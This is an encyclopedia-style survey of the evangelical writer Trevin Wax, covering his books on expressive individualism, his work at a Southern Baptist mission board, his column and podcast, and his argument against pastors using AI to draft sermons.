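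The term comes from *Habits of the Heart*, a study of American life by the sociologist Robert Bellah and his colleagues. The Heritage Foundation's *How Expressive Individualism Threatens Civil Society* quotes Bellah, who defined it as the belief that everyone has "a unique core of feeling and intuition" and ought to let it develop or show it to others. Wax also relies on Charles Taylor, a Canadian Catholic philosopher whose *A Secular Age* (2007) became popular with evangelical writers. Taylor calls the present "the age of authenticity", in which people believe that everyone has their own way of being human and should live it out rather than conform to a model set by society, the previous generation, or religious or political authorities.

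Wax took his description of the culture from Bellah and Taylor. His own contribution is mainly to show how that culture affects a church. If the great commandment is to be yourself, then sin is a failure to be yourself, and the remedy is to reassert yourself rather than repent. Wax thinks this belief fills churches with people who want religion to help them become who they already wish to be, rather than driving people away. This resembles the "therapeutic" counterfeit in *Counterfeit Gospels*, but now he could name the culture that produced it and trace its history.

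Wax is harder on authenticity than Taylor is. In *The Ethics of Authenticity* (1991), Taylor defended it as a real moral ideal that people had debased, and he wanted to recover it. Wax does leave room for a Christian version. He told David George Moore, in an interview for a blog at *Christianity Today*, that people are most truly themselves when they are most like Christ.

### Rethink Your Self

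B&H published *Rethink Your Self: The Power of Looking Up Before Looking In* on 20 October 2020, according to Life Is Story's *Rethink Your Self*. Wax had three readers in mind: a student facing big decisions, a Christian in their thirties, and an older person whose dreams had not worked out. He avoided church jargon and put nearly all the sociology in the endnotes.

*Rethink Your Self* (Wax, 2020) starts with the advice that graduation speakers give, such as "Follow your heart" and "You do you". Wax writes that it sounds exhilarating to a teenager but different to someone in their fifties. If anyone can achieve anything, people who haven't succeeded must conclude either that the world has cheated them or that they are failures.

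He thinks the advice reflects an order of priorities. Most people in his society look in to discover who they are, then look around for friends who will support what they have found. After that they may look up to God, or to some higher power, to add a spiritual side to a life they have already designed. Wax compares this with two other orders:

| Approach | Order | Who has the first say | Where Wax finds it |
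|---|---|---|---|
| Look in | In, around, up | The individual | Present-day Western society |
| Look around | Around, up, in | The community | Other parts of the world, and most of history |
| Look up | Up, around, in | God | The Bible |

Wax puts looking up first but still includes looking in. In his account, people learn from God what they are for, join a church that encourages and corrects them, and only then examine themselves. He expects them to keep their own personalities.

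He fills out the scheme with four words beginning with D. People who look in take responsibility for their own *definition* and consult their deepest *desires* to find it. They put the result on *display*, often online, and when it stops satisfying them they turn to *design*, which means reinventing themselves. People who look up take the words in reverse. They begin with God's design for human beings, display his character in their work and relationships, let him reshape their desires, and arrive at a definition of themselves. The scheme is easy to remember, but the argument is less tidy than the reversal suggests, because "design" means starting again in one list and God's original purpose in the other.

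The best of the early chapters is about criticism. Wax argues that people who find their identity by looking inward will hear a challenge to their choices as an attack on who they are. They are supposed to express themselves freely but never question how others do so. He told Smith that friendship has suffered as a result, because people once expected friends both to accept them and to warn them when they were going wrong, and now expect only acceptance.

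Readers disagreed about the book's plainness. DashHouse's review *Rethink Your Self* recommended it to pastors as easy to understand but deep. An early reader in NetGalley's *Member Reviews* called it basic and unnecessary because other books had covered the subject more fully. Both could be right, since Wax wrote it for people who would never read Bellah or Taylor.

### Would it persuade someone who does not believe in God?

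Wax told the ERLC, the SBC's ethics and public policy agency, that he wrote the book with non-Christians in mind and prayed that someone would come to faith through it. In the introduction, he asks nonreligious readers to keep an open mind.

An atheist could accept much of his case against looking in. A review in The Gospel Coalition picks out three reasons why desires cannot tell people who they are: people often don't know what they want, their desires conflict, and a desire does not reveal whether it is good or bad. None of these reasons depends on God, and together they show only that people need something besides their desires. Taylor argued in *The Ethics of Authenticity* that a worthwhile identity has to answer to something beyond the self, which could be the needs of other people or the demands of nature as well as the call of God.

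Wax answers that a community makes a poor starting point too, since it can demand conformity. Some communities do, but his argument by elimination works only if people must put one source first in everything. Most people seem to check their desires, friends and principles against one another. His claim in the introduction that the Bible's wisdom has stood the test of time doesn't help much either. By his own account, most people throughout history have found guidance by looking around, so that approach should do better on the same test.

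His evidence that looking inward makes people unhappy is also limited. A reader on the Goodreads page for the Spanish edition, *Reconsidera tu identidad*, repeats the book's survey figure that 91% of Americans agree that the best way to find yourself is to look within yourself. The figure shows that the slogan is popular, but not that these people put themselves before God or are worse off for agreeing. Dash points to rising anxiety and depression, but other changes could explain those.

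Another Goodreads reviewer, Marcelo Gonzalez, made the strongest objection in 2023. He liked the opening chapters but thought Wax treated looking up as more objective than it can be. People who learn about God from translators, pastors and books are looking around. Those who rely on prayer instead are looking in, because they have to decide whether they are hearing God or themselves. Wax could reply that he is talking about who has the final say, and that a person can misread an authority without replacing it. This is a good reply for someone who already believes that God has spoken, but it won't help an outsider who wants to know whether God exists or which of many authorities to trust.

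The positive half of the book, including its advice to look up first, therefore depends on the existence of a God who designed people. Wax told Moore that only this God can tell people what their deepest desires are. Even an atheist could grant that, if such a God exists, it would be strange to work out the purpose of one's life without consulting him.

Wax may not need the whole argument to persuade readers at once. He told Smith that he wanted to put "a pebble in someone's shoe", so that people who had not come to faith would at least begin to doubt the view of life they had always held. By that standard, the book could succeed with quite a sceptical reader. In an October 2020 Goodreads review, Mukesh Gupta said that he was not a Christian but found looking up, around and in "a powerful approach to rethink our lives". He also described himself as spiritually inclined, so he was probably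 already open to looking up before he read the book.

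## The mission board, the column and the podcast, 2021 to 2026

Wax started at the North American Mission Board (NAMB), the SBC's church-planting agency, on 1 August 2021. NAMB announced that he would be vice president of resources and research and lead a new group making free material for pastors and church planters (people who start new congregations). At LifeWay he had edited products that churches bought. NAMB could afford to give its material away because Southern Baptist churches support it through their giving.

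The board's president, Kevin Ezell, thought the SBC needed at least 1,250 new congregations a year, at least 600 of them newly planted, just to keep up with population growth. His biggest difficulty was finding enough qualified people to lead them. The new material was meant to help train church planters and to persuade small and rural churches that planting was not only for large ones. Wax's group would also do original research on missions and church leadership, and answer hard questions about Christian belief for the general public, who made millions of visits a year to NAMB's website.

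B&H Academic lists him as vice president of research and resource development, which differs slightly from the title in the announcement. By January 2025 NAMB was calling him vice president of resources and marketing, as its staff page also does. The change from research to marketing suggests that getting the material to churches became a larger part of his job, as it had been when he published the Christian Standard Bible.

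Wax has also taught courses on mission and ministry as a visiting professor at Wheaton College, an evangelical college in Illinois, and he now holds a similar post at Cedarville University, a Baptist school in Ohio. According to The Gospel Coalition, he has lectured several times on Christianity and culture at Wycliffe Hall, an Anglican theological college in Oxford. He is a fellow of TGC's Keller Center for Cultural Apologetics, which trains Christians to present their faith in a secular society.

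### Three books

*The Multi-Directional Leader* (2021) is a short book for pastors and other church leaders. Wax compares them to shepherds whose flock can be attacked from more than one side. He argues that many leaders are good at spotting one kind of danger but blind to the opposite kind, and that their followers reward them for it. He wants leaders who can face whichever threat is approaching. This differs from always taking the middle position, since on a given question the danger may come almost entirely from one side.

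In an interview for The Gospel Coalition on race and justice, Wax applied the idea to a subject that bitterly divided American evangelicals. He and the interviewer discussed the dangers on each side of the political spectrum and their relative size, and Wax offered the historic black church as a model. Relative size is the difficult question, because two pastors could agree to watch every side and still quarrel if one thinks racial injustice is the urgent problem and the other fears secular theories about it. Wax's advice might get them to listen to each other, but they would need evidence about their own congregations to settle who was right.

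*The Thrill of Orthodoxy* (2022) is about the beliefs that Christians share through the ancient creeds. The title recalls the English writer G. K. Chesterton, who described orthodoxy as a thrilling romance. Wax argues that heresy is narrower and less adventurous than the creeds, contrary to what people often imagine. A heresy usually keeps one Christian truth and drops another that is hard to reconcile with it. In the fourth century, for example, the priest Arius protected the belief that God is one by teaching that God had created the Son. The Nicene Creed affirmed both the oneness of God and the full divinity of Christ, which is harder to explain.

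The appeal to wonder is a good answer to churchgoers who find doctrine dull. Wax is mainly worried about Christians like these, who still accept the creeds but have stopped finding them remarkable.

In 2025 Wax published *The Gospel Way Catechism: 50 Truths That Take on the World*, written with Thomas West, a Nashville pastor who had previously started a church in London. A catechism teaches the faith through questions and answers, often meant to be memorized. This one follows Tim Keller's proposal for a "counter-catechism", which would teach Christian doctrine by contrasting it with what the surrounding culture teaches. Wax says in The Gospel Coalition's *A Tool for Spiritual Formation in a Secular Age* that Reformation catechisms did this too, but mainly in opposition to medieval Catholicism.

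West told The Gospel Coalition that the idea came to him on a London Underground train and that he first planned only a pamphlet for his own church. He brought in Wax, who checked with Keller that they would not be competing with him. Keller was working on something for his grandchildren and gave them his blessing a few months before he died. Wax and West listed the essential questions during a day at the Kilns, C. S. Lewis's old home in Oxford. They then spent a year working through one question a week in a London church, collected comments from pastors and theologians, and revised the text.

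Question 16, "What has gone wrong?", is an example of the method. Wax thinks the remedy people propose reveals what they believe is wrong with the world. Those who want more education blame ignorance, and those who want new laws or leaders blame injustice. Others think society stops them from being their true selves, which is the expressive individualism he discussed in his earlier books. Wax grants that all three can be real problems, but says sin underlies them. As in *This Is Our Time*, a Christian can begin by agreeing with a neighbour and then go "one level deeper".

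The neighbour will dispute whether sin is the deeper level. Socrates held that people do wrong only because they don't know what is good, so he would have put ignorance underneath sin. Wax's best evidence is that educated people in well-governed countries still knowingly do cruel things, which suggests that schools and laws are not enough. Besides, he told TGC that the book is fundamentally for new Christians and for older ones who want a "tune up", and they already accept that sin is the problem.

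One of the catechism's 50 chapters covers the animal sacrifices of ancient Israel, because Wax thinks the Bible's story makes no sense without them. He likes the common advice to find out what people in a culture are asking and answer with the gospel, but only as a starting point, since the Bible also raises questions they have not thought of. He finds a modern parallel to the sacrifices in online mobs that load blame onto one person and drive that person out. This is closer to the scapegoat, the goat that Israel sent into the wilderness carrying the people's sins, than to the animals killed on the altar.

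Some readers wondered whether anyone needed another catechism. West recalled Baptists asking whether they were even allowed to have one, although Baptists such as Benjamin Keach and Charles Spurgeon had produced catechisms, and he and Wax consulted both. High-church Anglicans objected that it was not the Westminster Catechism. TGC's Collin Hansen, who interviewed the two authors, answered with Keller's example of Korean converts who want to know how to treat their parents and ancestors, a subject he said the classic catechisms do not cover. This is slightly overstated, since the Heidelberg and Westminster catechisms both explain the commandment to honour one's parents, though neither deals with rites for the dead.

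Both authors expect the catechism to need revising because it is aimed at one period. Wax said gender theory was at its peak while they were writing and is probably subsiding now. When Hansen asked what a catechism would have to cover in 20 years, Wax mentioned new reproductive technologies and transhumanism, which he described as the idea of extending life and consciousness. He agreed when Hansen added assisted dying. A version of the catechism for children aged 8 to 12 followed in 2026.

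### The column

In his column for The Gospel Coalition, which readers can also get by email, Wax often writes about what pastors should and should not do.

Wax's column *The Pastor and the Pundit*, one of The Gospel Coalition's editors' choices for 2025, is about politics in the pulpit. Wax had seen videos urging Christians to behave more like Charlie Kirk, the conservative activist known for his campus debates, than like Keller. He replies that the two men had different jobs. He is answering a reasonable argument that, because church members listen to political commentary all week, perhaps their pastor should become the main influence on how they see the world.

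Wax thinks a pastor who tries this becomes one more voice among many, and people stop hearing the one message he is there to give. The pastor would also have to speak with authority on subjects he doesn't understand. Wax quotes the pastor John Piper, who says he seldom knows enough about economic or international questions to tell a congregation what to think. Wax also approves of Albert Mohler's daily podcast commenting on the news, because Mohler is not a pastor. Wax adds that the older, more liberal Protestant denominations went wrong when their leaders moved from biblical principles to detailed policies.

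The argument from expertise works well for tariffs and less well for questions that are mainly moral. Many white Southern pastors once avoided speaking about racial segregation on the grounds that it was political. Wax does not want that kind of silence. He leaves room for biblical principles and recalls that *Counterfeit Gospels* warned against both a gospel that ignores society and one that replaces the cross with a cause. But Christians disagree about where a principle ends and a policy begins, and the column gives pastors little help in deciding.

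Wax writes that for several years most criticism of his position came from readers who wanted churches to mobilise for causes associated with the political left, but that it now comes from people who want to mobilise them for the right. He intends to keep "banging the same drum". The change in his critics suggests that he has kept roughly the same position while the pressure on evangelicals has changed.

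Mere Orthodoxy, an online Christian magazine, also published his article "Should We Prioritize Evangelism in Missions?" on 12 February 2026. The title refers to an old dispute about whether missionaries should put preaching ahead of relief and other good works. His employer supports both evangelism and compassion ministry.

### Reconstructing Faith

Wax created and hosts *Reconstructing Faith*, a NAMB podcast about how churches can recover from their failures. The name is a response to "deconstruction", the word many former and doubting evangelicals use for taking apart the beliefs they grew up with. Art Toalston (2025), writing for NAMB, reported that the first two seasons had 22 episodes and that a third would start on 23 January 2025. Wax scripts each episode and combines his narration with interviews, usually with two or three people.

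In "Sledgehammers Don't Build Anything", the first episode of the second season, Wax says that rebuilding does not mean avoiding hard questions or accepting everything one's community taught. He distinguishes between people who attack Christian communities for their mistakes in order to discredit them and people who admit the evil but want to correct it by the Bible's standard. The distinction is useful for examining one's own motives, but it is a risky way to judge other people's criticism, because an accusation can be true whatever the accuser wants. Newspaper reporters, not church leaders, set off the SBC's reckoning with sexual abuse in 2019, and their reports did not depend on a shared belief in the Bible's authority.

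Other episodes deal with pornography, burnout, denominations and social media. Another is about the roughly 40 million American adults, or 15%, who have stopped going to church in the past 25 years. Those figures come from research by Jim Davis and Michael Graham, who interviewed Wax about the podcast for The Gospel Coalition. They asked him about the history of church crises and Christianity in other parts of the world, a subject he had been thinking about since his time in Romania.

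### Artificial intelligence

The sixth episode of the podcast's second season, released before the third season began in January 2025, covers artificial intelligence. NAMB's description of the episode, *No One Knows What's Real Anymore*, calls AI the most powerful predictive tool people have created and "scary good" at predicting human behaviour. The episode covers what will happen when it becomes even harder to tell truth from falsehood, or a person's work from a machine's, and what will become of church unity if people live in "parallel online AI-influenced universes" and no longer agree on what is going on in the world.

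These are different problems. If someone circulates a fabricated video of a pastor, the church can investigate and tell its members that the video is false. Fact-checking won't help two members who have seen only accurate reports, but different ones chosen to suit each of them. The second problem is close to Wax's worry in *This Is Our Time* that a phone surrounds its owner with a small, personalised world. The first season's episode on social media had warned about online communities that take people away from their neighbours and fellow church members. A congregation at least brings people with different feeds into the same room, although many Americans now choose a church whose politics they share.

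Wax makes his own case most fully in a column for The Gospel Coalition about pastors who use ChatGPT or Gemini to prepare sermons. He finds the tools' abilities "astonishing". Most pastors he meets are cautious but will let a program suggest ideas, illustrations or an outline, as long as they interpret the Bible themselves. They usually explain their caution by saying that a pastor who stops studying will lose the ability to study, and that a program does not know the congregation.

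He expects this caution to fade. Teachers can tell students that outlining is good practice, but students who already use other tools to save time will see no reason to refuse one more. Pastors are in the same position, and each small step will look reasonable.

Wax therefore turns to Piper's argument that a computer can produce correct statements about God but cannot worship, because worship also involves feeling rightly about him and a machine cannot feel. Preaching is supposed to lead people into worship, so in Wax's view a pastor who relies on a machine to prepare a sermon takes the heart out of it. Piper calls it wicked to have AI write even the first draft, because doing so misleads listeners about what the preacher thinks and feels.

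A pastor could meet the point about honesty by telling the congregation where the draft came from. The point about worship would remain, but it needs refining. Clergy have read out other people's sermons for centuries, and the Church of England issued a book of them for that purpose in 1547. A printed sermon had an author who could worship, but the man reading it might have felt nothing. A pastor who lets a program arrange his points might still be deeply moved by the passage. The important thing seems to be whether the text has affected the preacher, and the danger of AI is that it removes the hours of study in which that normally happens.

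On that reading, Wax's argument is more like the one about skill than he suggests, though it should last longer. A pastor may stop caring about a skill once a program does the job better, but no program, however good, can love God for him. Wax fears sermons that are sound, well illustrated and polished but have no heart, so better AI would not resolve his concern.

Nathan Leamer, a Washington consultant who works on AI policy, responded to Wax in September 2025 in WORLD's *Building hope in the age of AI*. He agrees with Wax's warning that, in Leamer's paraphrase, AI-generated content will lack the depth and "pastoral presence" of preaching led by the Holy Spirit. But he thinks this calls for discernment rather than disengagement. His best example is a church for immigrants and refugees in northern Virginia that uses AI to translate its weekly service into nearly 20 languages. He also cites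 a survey by the research company Barna in which over half of pastors saw potential for AI to help with research and administration.

Most of this is compatible with Wax's column, which is about writing sermons. The immigrants in Virginia still hear what their own preacher prepared, translated into another language. Wax and Leamer disagree more about whether discernment will last. Leamer's position is much like the cautious openness that Wax expects to fade, and Leamer already hopes to go further. He uses AI to research texts for his small group and would like a "TheologianGPT", built on 2,000 years of theology and sermons and approved by a Christian institution he trusts.
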